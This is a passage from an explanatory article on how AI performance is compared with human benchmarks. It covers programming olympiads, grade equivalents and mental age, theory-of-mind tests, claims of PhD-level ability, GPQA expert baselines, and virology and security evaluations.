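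Some ratings fell when the same models faced newer contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points within a few rounds, ending at around 1400. Zheng and colleagues suggest that contest organisers may have begun choosing problems that exploit AI models' weaknesses, to stop people from cheating with them. If so, the rating would fall even though the model and the human users had not changed.

### Medals at the informatics and mathematics olympiads

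The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. Contestants have two five-hour sessions to solve six problems worth 100 points each, and they earn partial credit for programs that handle only the easier cases. About the top twelfth of contestants win gold medals, the next sixth win silver and the next quarter win bronze, so about half win a medal.

According to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), nearly 400 people took part in 2026, so about 33 would have won gold. This fits the Chinese team's results, as the contestant in 13th place won gold and the one in 38th won silver. The minimum score for gold was 438.3 points in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have won gold in 2026 but not in 2025.

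OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. This put it at the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. A year later, another OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

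In 2026 an Nvidia system scored 535.4 points at the olympiad, while the human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they ran the system during the olympiad, before the problems became public. It had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access, but it was not an official entrant, and the organisers did not supervise the run.

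The system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it generated 200 candidate programs for a problem, submitted ten and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round, it generated 1,000 and again submitted ten. At its peak, the system used 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources. The extra hardware hardly matters if the question is whether a machine can solve such problems in ten hours, but it matters much more if the question is whether a machine reasons as efficiently as a gifted teenager.

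The margin of 37 points was also fairly small compared with the variation between runs. After the contest, the researchers ran a more general version of the system five times, and its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The lowest score would have left it just behind Xu. By October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported that a different system had scored the full 600 points on the same problems, although they were public by then.

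A total score can also hide large differences between problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested an AI solver on three tasks from past olympiads. On one, it scored 28.6 points above the average contestant and came within about ten points of the average gold medallist. On the other two, it scored below the average contestant.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also awards medals by rank, in similar proportions. Its contestants write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that its system scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. Willison (2025) notes that neither system used tools.

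In 2026 the gold medal cutoff at the International Mathematical Olympiad fell to 29 points. An Nvidia system took part officially and received 30 from the olympiad's graders, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a score that would have missed gold in 2025. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The system's own checking programs had estimated its score at about 32, so official grading mattered even where the proofs were mostly right.

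Other models did better in unofficial tests. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The open model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points with its developer's coding agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn, a different program for directing the model's work. Only the second score was above the gold line. Another AI model checked each proof and three former medallists reviewed the checks, so these scores are less certain than Nvidia's official one.

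"Gold-medal performance" can describe very different results. Nvidia's mathematics system finished one point above the gold-medal cutoff, while its programming system outscored every contestant.

### The AtCoder finals of 2025 and 2026

The IOI is for school students, and many of the strongest contest programmers are adults. The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held each year in Japan, bring together twelve of the world's best in each of two divisions. In the algorithm division, contestants must find exact, efficient solutions to mathematical problems. In the heuristic division, they spend many hours improving an approximate solution to one open-ended problem that nobody is likely to solve perfectly.

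An OpenAI model entered the heuristic final in July 2025 and led for most of the ten-hour contest. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it and won. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* puts his margin at about 9.5%. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

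The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals for university teams, enough for first place. Before the next AtCoder finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular four-hour heuristic contests, ahead of 804 people.

In July 2026 an OpenAI system won both divisions of the finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem they expected to favour people, but Dębiak guessed the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. It had no internet access. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion who works at OpenAI, described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a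 small program that let it use more computing power on each problem.

Different problems were hard for people and for the system in the algorithm final. The Decoder reports that none of the human finalists solved problems C or E. The system solved C quickly but was stuck for about three hours on D, which at least one person solved. It solved E last. Minaiev had expected it to solve every problem, but thought D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen.

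This is stronger evidence than the IOI result that an AI system can outperform people. The reference population was twelve of the world's best adult contestants, and the system scored nearly twice as many points as any of them. With only twelve people, though, a percentile would add nothing to the statement that the system beat them all.

### Contest problems and programmers' work

An Understanding AI article described the 2026 finals as probably the last realistic chance for people to beat the top models in a programming contest, but argued that human programmers are not obsolete, "at least not yet".

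Professional programmers spend much of their time finding out what a client needs or changing other people's large programs without breaking them, and a contest rank provides little direct evidence of either skill. Dębiak describes AtCoder's algorithm problems as requiring a lot of thought but being relatively easy to turn into code. Each comes with a complete description and a judge that checks the answer. Ficek and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not apply beyond contest programming.

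Contest skill and practical skill have nevertheless improved together. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also tested OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from software projects. o3 resolved 22.8 percentage points more of them than o1 did, and its Codeforces rating was about 1,050 points higher. Better general reasoning may explain both gains, so a higher rating can indicate progress in practical work, but it doesn't measure how much of that work a model can do.

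Some of the value of contests for people depends little on who wins. In the profile *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, 홍 (2026) attributes Dębiak's intuition to years of struggling with problems, failing and revising his solutions. The journalist argues that building this kind of judgement remains worthwhile even if AI takes first place.

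## School grades and mental ages

Programming contests compare machines with some of the best human performers, but many other comparisons use children. A chatbot is said to write "at an eighth-grade level" or to understand other people "like a six-year-old". Educational testers have long given pupils scores of this kind, though many testers advise against using them.

### Computing a grade equivalent

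American schools number their grades from 1 to 12, and most children start grade 1 at about age six. A grade equivalent gives the grade and month of the school year at which a score is typical, so 8.4 means the fourth month of eighth grade.

To build the scale, a test publisher gives one test to several neighbouring grades. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong uses the example of a fourth-grade test that third- and fifth-graders also take. The publisher then finds the median score of each grade. Central Rivers AEA (2017), an American education agency, explains that the median score in spring gets the grade number plus 0.8, so the typical seventh-grader scores 7.8. Interpolation fills the gaps:

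grade equivalent = lower grade's value + (score − lower grade's median) ÷ (higher grade's median − lower grade's median)

Suppose the spring medians on a fourth-grade test are 22 points in grade 3, 30 in grade 4 and 36 in grade 5. A pupil who scores 33 gets a grade equivalent of 4.8 + (33 − 30) ÷ (36 − 30) = 5.3. A score of 45 is above every median, so the publisher has to extrapolate. At six points per grade, the result is 5.8 + 9 ÷ 6 = 7.3, although no sixth- or seventh-grader took the test.

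A third-grader's grade equivalent of 7.0 means that the child did as well on third-grade material as a typical pupil at the start of seventh grade would. Parents sometimes take it to mean that the child is ready for seventh-grade work. But a child who multiplies quickly and accurately may get this score without ever having seen a negative number, because a third-grade test doesn't cover them.

The units are also uneven. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* points out that raw scores rise faster among younger children. In the example above, a year of progress is eight points between grades 3 and 4 but only six between grades 4 and 5. Where the medians are very close together, one or two lucky guesses can add a whole year to the result.

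In 1981 the International Reading Association, a professional body for reading teachers, passed a resolution against grade equivalents. MetaMetrics, which sells a competing reading scale, quotes the resolution as urging testers to "abandon the practice". Pearson, a test publisher, advises against using these scores for diagnosis or for placing pupils. A 1990 textbook by Woolfolk, quoted by SUNY Cortland, reports that most educators and psychologists prefer not to use them at all.

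### Mental age

The older version of this idea is mental age. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first widely accepted intelligence test in Paris in 1905, and later versions matched a child's score with the age at which the average child did equally well. The German psychologist William Stern then proposed dividing by the child's real age:

intelligence quotient (IQ) = 100 × mental age ÷ actual age

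The ratio formula for IQ divides mental age by actual age and multiplies by 100, so an eight-year-old with a mental age of ten has an IQ of 125. The formula doesn't work for adults, because scores stop rising with age. If the average 40-year-old scores no higher than the average 16-year-old, the formula gives that 40-year-old an IQ of 40. Modern tests instead compare people with others of their own age, setting the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Age equivalents are still used alongside these scores. HMH, an educational publisher, defines an age equivalent as the age at which a given score is the median.

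Disabled activists and some researchers object that mental age is inaccurate and reductive. An adult with a "mental age of eight" has the same score as an average eight-year-old on one test, but has decades of experience and an adult's relationships, interests and habits. The two may have answered different questions correctly. A language model has even less in common with an eight-year-old than such an adult does.

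### Three meanings of "eighth-grade level"

When someone describes an AI system as working at an eighth-grade level, the claim may be that:

- the questions come from eighth-grade material;
- the system's score equals a typical eighth-grader's score on the same test; or
- the system has the general abilities of an eighth-grader.

A tester can choose eighth-grade questions without testing any pupils, but showing that an AI matches a typical eighth-grader's score requires results from real eighth-graders tested under similar conditions. Claiming that it has an eighth-grader's general abilities requires much more evidence, including evidence of abilities that schools don't test because nearly every pupil has them.

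### Exams and problems from a school grade

In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its program Aristo had scored 91.6% on New York's eighth-grade science exam. Three years earlier, the best system had scored 59.3%. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni et al., 2019) explains that Aristo took only the multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The researchers left out diagrams because they were studying language and reasoning. They also left out questions that require a written answer, nearly all of which involve diagrams. About a quarter of the exam remained, so Aristo had shown that it could answer roughly 23% of all the questions.

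The researchers loosely compare the result with 85%, the state's mark for distinction, but that mark covers the whole exam and laboratory work. They don't report how pupils scored on the questions Aristo took. Aristo's level was therefore "eighth-grade" only because the questions came from an eighth-grade exam.

The grade of the exam made little difference to Aristo's scores. On papers from 2017 to 2019 it averaged 92.8% for fourth grade and 93.3% for eighth, whereas an eighth-grader would find the fourth-grade paper much easier. It also scored over 83% on twelfth-grade questions of the same type. Yet it got only 6% on a simple counting test, where random guessing would have scored about 25%. One question asked how many objects Daniel is holding after he picks up a football, drops it and gets the milk. Aristo had a bias towards the answer "three". An ordinary twelfth-grader needs no training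 for such tests, but Clark and colleagues note that Aristo could do them almost perfectly after training on them.

Aristo is now of historical interest. Current models can take exams with pictures, but the format still affects scores, as Gemini 3 Pro scored much lower on image-only questions in *LiveK12Bench*.

The mathematics set GSM8K, short for "grade school math", also takes its level from its questions. OpenAI released its 8,500 word problems in 2021. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) write that the problems take two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic, and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. This is a judgement about the problems and wasn't derived by giving them to students in several grades and finding each grade's median score.

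OpenAI gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who solved 60%. Its best system solved 55% of the same problems, which OpenAI described as about 90% as many as "real kids". The system used a version of GPT-3 to write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, called a verifier, to choose among them. The children's ages span several grades and OpenAI doesn't report how many took part, so the score can't be converted to a grade equivalent. The children also missed two in five problems, which is a reason to be careful with the label "grade school".

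Cobbe and colleagues estimated that reaching 80% only by training a larger model on the problems would take 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. Better methods made that unnecessary. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models were scoring about 95% by early 2025 and that about 5% of the problems were faulty, so scores on GSM8K had little room left to rise. After removing faulty questions from GSM8K and fourteen other easy test sets, the researchers found that models still made mistakes, including on elementary arithmetic problems.

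### Scores matched to a child's age

Programs have matched typical pupils' scores since the 1960s, when one by Evans solved visual analogy questions from an IQ test. Depending on the version, it scored between slightly below the median ninth-grader and slightly above the median twelfth-grader, according to Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015). Half a century later, their own study placed a much larger system at the level of a four-year-old. The larger system scored lower because Evans wrote his program for one type of question, while Ohlsson and colleagues used questions that their system's creators had probably never considered.

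The researchers gave ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts from web users, such as that a fawn is a deer, the verbal part of a widely used IQ test for children aged four to seven. The questions are open-ended and cover word meanings, similarities between things and reasons for everyday behaviour. The researchers wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn the questions into database queries, and Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers.

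Converting the score to an IQ requires the child's age, which ConceptNet doesn't have. The researchers therefore tried several ages. The percentiles in this table follow from the IQs on a normal curve:

| Assumed age | Verbal IQ | Percentile among children of that age |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 50th |
| 5 | 88 | 21st |
| 7 | 72 | 3rd |

The score also depended on which three of the five verbal subtests were combined, a choice the examiner may make. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet was at the 21st percentile on its worst set and the 79th on its best. It did well on vocabulary but poorly on questions that asked for reasons. Ohlsson and colleagues deny that it had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. In a practice question that described a big yellowish-brown cat from Africa whose males have manes, its top answer was "dog", followed by "farm". Today's chatbots routinely answer questions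 like these.

The best-known comparison of language models with children concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or want. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn has the label "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. To pass, a child or model must predict that Sam will expect chocolate.

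Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several models 40 such tasks and matched their scores with children's ages. After criticism, he rewrote the stories and added controls in which the character has a true belief, for example because Sam looks into the bag. A model that always assumes the character is wrong fails these controls. Kosinski's revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gives very different ages for two of the models:

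| Model | Original tasks solved | Matching age | Revised tasks solved | Matching age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 70% | 6 | 5% | below 3 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 90% | 7 | 20% | below 3 |
| GPT-4 | 95% | none given | 75% | 6 |

GPT-3.5 thus lost more than four years of "mental age" because the test changed. Some of the drop is due to strict scoring, since a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly to solve one task in the revised version. If errors were random, a model that answered 90% of prompts correctly would solve only 0.9^16, or about 19%, of the tasks. The children's scores come from a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies, which used different stories and usually scored them less strictly. If the models had been scored as the children were, they would probably have matched older children.

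Other evidence suggests that the ages were too high. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unchanged stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is away. It scored 0% when the container was transparent and 0% when the object was on the container instead of in it. An older GPT-3 model had scored 67% and 71% on those two versions.

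Shapira and colleagues think the models relied partly on familiar patterns in the stories. They add that a person's success on one theory-of-mind task is evidence of a wider ability, but a model's may not be. Kosinski replies that a model which fails a story about a transparent container may not understand transparency. This is a fair defence of the claim that the model can track beliefs, but a poor defence of the comparison with six-year-olds, because six-year-olds know that people can see through glass.

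Later models are more reliable. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning models handled most such changes and failed completely on only two. Even GPT-4 did better in other tests. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which used a sample of 1,907 people, found that GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs but had difficulty recognising when a speaker had made a tactless remark. On false beliefs, GPT-4 therefore matched either six-year-olds or a general human sample, depending on the stories and the scoring.

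Kosinski did not test children, but some researchers have. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study that compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10 on more complex beliefs and non-literal language. Models trained to follow instructions could outperform the children. However, *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) points out that children typically see these stories in picture books, while nearly all tests of language models use only text.

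Young children can outscore AI models on visual tests. In *KidVis* (2026), a test of basic visual perception, children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 and GPT-5 scored 67.3. Only three children took part, too few to establish what is typical at that age, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that leading models struggled with visual skills that children acquire before they can talk, even though Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on a set of college-level questions with images.

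### From preschooler to PhD

People also use school levels to describe the progress of AI as a whole. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He expects another jump of the same size by about 2027, which would take models to the level of PhDs and top experts.

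OpenAI's executives have made similar comparisons. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, did so in an interview at Dartmouth College in June 2024, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, did so when he introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. They disagree about where the models belong:

| Model | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Elementary-school pupil | Toddler | High-school student |
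| GPT-4 | Smart high-school student | Smart high-school student | College student |
| Later models | PhD or expert by about 2027 | PhD on specific tasks within a few years | PhD-level expert on any topic (GPT-5) |

Estimates of GPT-3's mental age range from two to seventeen. A disagreement that large would be hard to sustain if the estimates came from a test. Aschenbrenner cites exam results for GPT-4, including its disputed 90th percentile on the bar exam, but assigns levels to the earlier models mainly by describing what they could do. He acknowledges that comparisons with human intelligence are flawed and that GPT-4's abilities were uneven, but still considers the analogy informative.

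As a forecast, the ladder depends on four premises:

1. Preschoolers, high-school students and PhDs are at different points on a single scale of ability.
2. Each model has one position on that scale.
3. The distance from preschooler to high-school student is about the same as the distance from there to expert.
4. Equal multiplications of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, move models equal distances along the scale.

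The scale is hard to construct even for people. Preschoolers would score almost nothing on a test that could distinguish between doctoral students, so testers would have to link many overlapping tests, each for neighbouring ages. American Institutes for Research's *Validity Issues Involved in Cross Grade Scaling* (2012) explains that the interpretations people draw from such linked scores need their own evidence. The steps on the scale also don't measure the same quantity. The content changes from recognising letters to analysing novels. Nearly all children move from preschool to elementary school, and growing up accounts for much of what they gain. Only a small, self-selected group goes on to a doctorate, which mostly adds knowledge and research training in one field.

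The models also have no single position on a scale of grades or ages. GPT-4 passed the bar exam but solved as many of Kosinski's revised tasks as six-year-olds. GPT-3 could write more fluent paragraphs than any preschooler, but even after training on GSM8K it solved only about 30% of the problems, half the share that children aged 9 to 12 solved. An average of such results depends on which tasks are included.

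Treating school levels as equally spaced has the same weakness as using grade equivalents, whose units vary in size even within one subject. The order of the levels doesn't show that any two jumps are equally large. Effective compute is easier to estimate. Aschenbrenner puts its growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 factors of ten and expects another three to six in the following four years. Converting that growth into school levels requires a rate, which depends on the level assigned to each model. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, Aschenbrenner's labels move from elementary school to high school, while Altman's move only from high school to college.

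The prediction of another large jump has nevertheless held up well. GPT-4 was a weak contest programmer by the standards of 2026, when AI systems outscored every human finalist at AtCoder. Contest results show that improvement without any estimate of the models' mental ages.

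## Claims of expert or PhD-level performance

Aschenbrenner and Altman both put the doctorate at the top of their scales, and AI companies often describe their models as "PhD-level". The label is harder to interpret than a school grade, because candidates earn a doctorate by spending several years on original research and defending it before specialists in their field, not by reaching a certain score.

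People who call a system "PhD-level" may mean that a test's questions are hard enough for people with doctorates (doctoral questions), that the system scores as well on such questions as those people do (doctoral scores), or that it can do the research that earns the degree (doctoral work). One of these can easily be true without the others. Answering 30% of a set of doctoral questions correctly is well short of a doctoral score, and even a model that answers 95% correctly has still done no research.

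### Altman's claim and the replies to it

Altman made the best-known claim when he introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* quotes him as comparing the model to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". No person fits that description, because a doctorate covers one narrow field. A specialist in protein folding may know no more about medieval trade than any other educated person.

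OpenAI had made a more careful claim a year earlier. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 outscored a panel of experts with doctorates on a science test, but adds that this does not make the model more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that such experts should be able to solve.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called talk of "PhD intelligences" nonsense a month after the GPT-5 launch. He accepted that models had some abilities at that level but denied that they performed at it in general. He said a chatbot could still make simple mistakes in school mathematics or counting if a user phrased the question in a certain way. He also thought models lacked great scientists' ability to spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. That last standard is a high bar for the label, since most people with doctorates are not great scientists.

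The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow tried to make the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" testable. In Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), he defines it as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. He based this on the oral exam in many doctoral programmes, where candidates answer questions about a list of papers. Fortnow gave GPT-5 two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not, so a reader has to work out how both can be right. He found GPT-5's answers a little too technical but thought it would probably have passed such an exam.

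Under Fortnow's definition, a PhD-level system must do more than score well on exams but need not be able to write a thesis. He pointed out that a doctorate also requires significant original research, which language models had mostly not produced by September 2025. One of his readers proposed a stricter definition, which requires a system to be able to write a thesis under a supervisor's direction.

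Claus Wilke, whom FlowingData quotes, thinks calling models "PhD-level" is misguided because a doctorate requires tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence. Models presumably have tenacity as long as somebody pays for the computing. He thinks they lack the ability to reason, to reflect on their own thinking and to keep an accurate picture of a research topic as it develops. Researchers also have to deal with facts that few people have written about. If Wilke is right, even a high score on a harder exam is weak evidence that a model can do doctoral work. FlowingData adds that most users would rather have a diligent intern, since a doctoral researcher takes five to seven years to produce an uncertain answer.

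### The experts and non-experts of GPQA

Most claims of PhD-level performance rest on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), released in late 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same subject tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these specialists had PhDs or were working towards them.

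The compilers also wanted questions that nobody could answer with a search engine, so they tested each one on skilled people from outside the subject. These non-experts could use the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They scored 34%, compared with 65% for the experts.

Random guessing would score 25%. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, the share of questions that they can really answer is

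share answered without guessing = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts, so even the experts could work out only about half of the questions in their own subject.

From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes the non-experts as doctoral candidates in other fields, so 34% is also a score of people at PhD level. The experts' 65% combines physicists answering physics questions with chemists answering chemistry questions, and no single person took the whole test as a model does. If each subject had the same number of questions, a chemist who scored 65% in chemistry and 34% in each of the other two subjects would score about 44% overall. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, far below the experts but not far below this hypothetical chemist.

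### Why the "PhD score" ranges from 65% to 81%

Articles and leaderboards give at least four different expert scores for GPQA:

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's own experts | The full set | Nothing |
| 74% | The same experts | The full set | Clear mistakes that the experts later recognised do not count against them |
| 81.3% | The same experts | The Diamond subset | The compilers chose the questions partly because experts had answered them correctly |
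| 69.7% | A different panel, recruited by OpenAI | The Diamond subset | New people answered |

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give the first two figures and explain that the 74% discounts errors that the experts themselves identified. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead attributes the rise to flawed questions. The difference matters because experts can make errors on sound questions. The nine-point rise suggests that between a quarter and a third of the experts' wrong answers were errors they later identified, depending on whether the discounted answers are counted as correct or removed from the total.

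The adjusted figure helps to judge the test. If experts agree that they made a mistake after seeing the official answer, that answer is probably right. The adjusted figure is less suitable for comparison with a model, because nobody gives the model a second look at its wrong answers. Checking one's work is also part of being an expert, and the unadjusted score reflects how well the experts did this.

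GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report, has 198 questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes them as questions that the expert validators answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. The experts' score on this subset is too high because their correct answers were used to select the questions. If every question were equally hard and each expert had a 65% chance of answering it correctly, two experts would both be right on about 42% of the questions (0.65 × 0.65). Selecting those questions would give the two experts a perfect score, but a third expert would still get only 65% of them right.

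LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. Under the strict rule it would be 100%, so the compilers must have kept some questions that an expert missed. Two experts answered each of the 198 questions, so about 74 of the 396 answers were wrong. More than a third of the questions had one wrong answer, assuming none had two. The compilers probably kept a question when the expert who missed it later recognised the mistake.

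OpenAI's panel is closest to the third expert in the example, since its members did not help choose the questions. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reports that they scored just under 70%. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA* gives the exact figure, 69.7%, but attributes it to the original GPQA paper, almost certainly by mistake. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* wrongly compares models' scores on Diamond with the 65% expert score from the full set.

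The best of the four figures for comparison with models on Diamond is 69.7%, because it comes from the Diamond questions and from people whose answers did not influence which questions were selected. But OpenAI's announcement leaves out how many experts took part, how long they had and whether they could search the web.

### How far models have passed the experts

In 2024, whether o1 outperformed experts depended on the baseline. OpenAI reported that o1 answered 77.3% of the Diamond questions correctly, above the 69.7% baseline but below the 81.3% one. Vals AI later measured the same model at 73.2%, which would also put it below the adjusted 74% baseline. o1 scored 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry, so its lead over the panel's overall average came mainly from physics.

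Which version of the expert score is used matters very little now, because the highest GPQA score that Artificial Analysis lists, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is above all of them. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models because so many score above 90%, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated".

Scores this high may be close to the test's ceiling. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra missed only about seven questions on the whole test. If the estimate is right, the model gave the expected answer to some invalid questions, perhaps by luck or because they were in its training data. A difference of a point or two between the leading models is therefore almost no evidence of which has more scientific knowledge.

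GPQA supports the claim that models have reached PhD-level scores on short, four-option questions in three sciences. That claim no longer depends on which experts the models are compared with.

### Virologists and the 94% figure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) of 2025 comes closer to what specialists do at work. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. Sixty-eight of them together contributed more than 500 questions from their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer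 with a web search.

For the human baseline, each virologist answered a separate set of questions matched to their self-declared areas of expertise. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that none of them answered a question they had helped write or review. The virologists could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Their average score was 22.1%.

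OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The researchers compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that virologist was given, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. This differs slightly from a percentile rank because the virologists did not all take the same test. However, it is fairer to them than a common test would have been, because a specialist in growing viruses in cell cultures, for example, did not lose points on a technique that only other laboratories use.

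| Model | Score on the whole test | Share of virologists outscored |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |

AI Frontiers puts o3 at the 95th percentile and reports 57 contributing experts, but neither it nor SecureBio reports how many people took the baseline test. If 50 people took it, each would account for two percentile points, and the baseline would be too small to distinguish the 94th percentile from the 95th.

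The experts' low score is the most surprising part of the result. SecureBio notes that every official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individuals were worse than expected at finding it. Models may do better because they were trained on the writing of hundreds of specialists. This is plausible, but it means the test partly measures agreement with a small group. SecureBio also found a few questions on which AI systems consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

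On the VCT, as on JEE Advanced, a model can rank high without mastering the material. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists but answered only 43.8% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy is more relevant than its rank to a researcher deciding whether to trust its advice on a failed experiment.

Safety evaluators have a particular reason to want the 94% figure. Techniques for developing vaccines can also help someone cause an outbreak, and so far the shortage of people with the necessary skill has been a form of protection. A policymaker can't tell from a raw score of 43.8% whether a model weakens that protection, but a model that outscores most specialists on the problems that stop beginners plausibly does. AI Frontiers complains that some companies have begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that practising virologists would fall below them.

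A high VCT score still does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. SecureBio stresses that the test does not measure hazard itself, since it covers techniques that are standard in everyday research. Answering a question about an experiment is also easier than carrying one out. The team asked some of the participants whether they used language models in their own work, and all said no, although almost all expected large gains from a model that could perform that well on the test.

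### Expert levels at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses "expert level" in two ways in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

To measure PhD-level performance in biology and chemistry, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and had specialists answer them. The specialists averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Not all of them had doctorates, because the institute also accepted "equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. By 2025 the best model's biology score was 60% higher than the specialists' average in relative terms, which puts it at about 61% (38% × 1.6). On questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best systems scored almost 90% higher, which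 puts them at about 83%.

In cybersecurity, the institute grades tasks by the experience a person would typically need to complete them. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year, and expert-level tasks require more than ten. A model first completed an expert-level task in 2025, while the best models succeeded at about half of the apprentice-level tasks. The term "expert-level" describes the tasks, as "doctoral" does in "doctoral questions" in science. One success shows that a model can sometimes complete a task that usually requires more than ten years of experience, but a person with that experience would rarely fail half of the apprentice-level tasks.

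The institute does not consider knowledge enough for a model to match the help that a researcher with a doctorate gives in a laboratory, so it also ran studies with people. Non-experts who used AI models to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. For a safety evaluator, this is more direct evidence than a comparison with experts, because it measures how much AI helps a beginner.

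### Research projects given to AI agents

Doctoral work is harder to test than doctoral knowledge because new research has no answer key. Several researchers tried to test it in 2026, and their results varied with the length of the project and the freedom it allowed.

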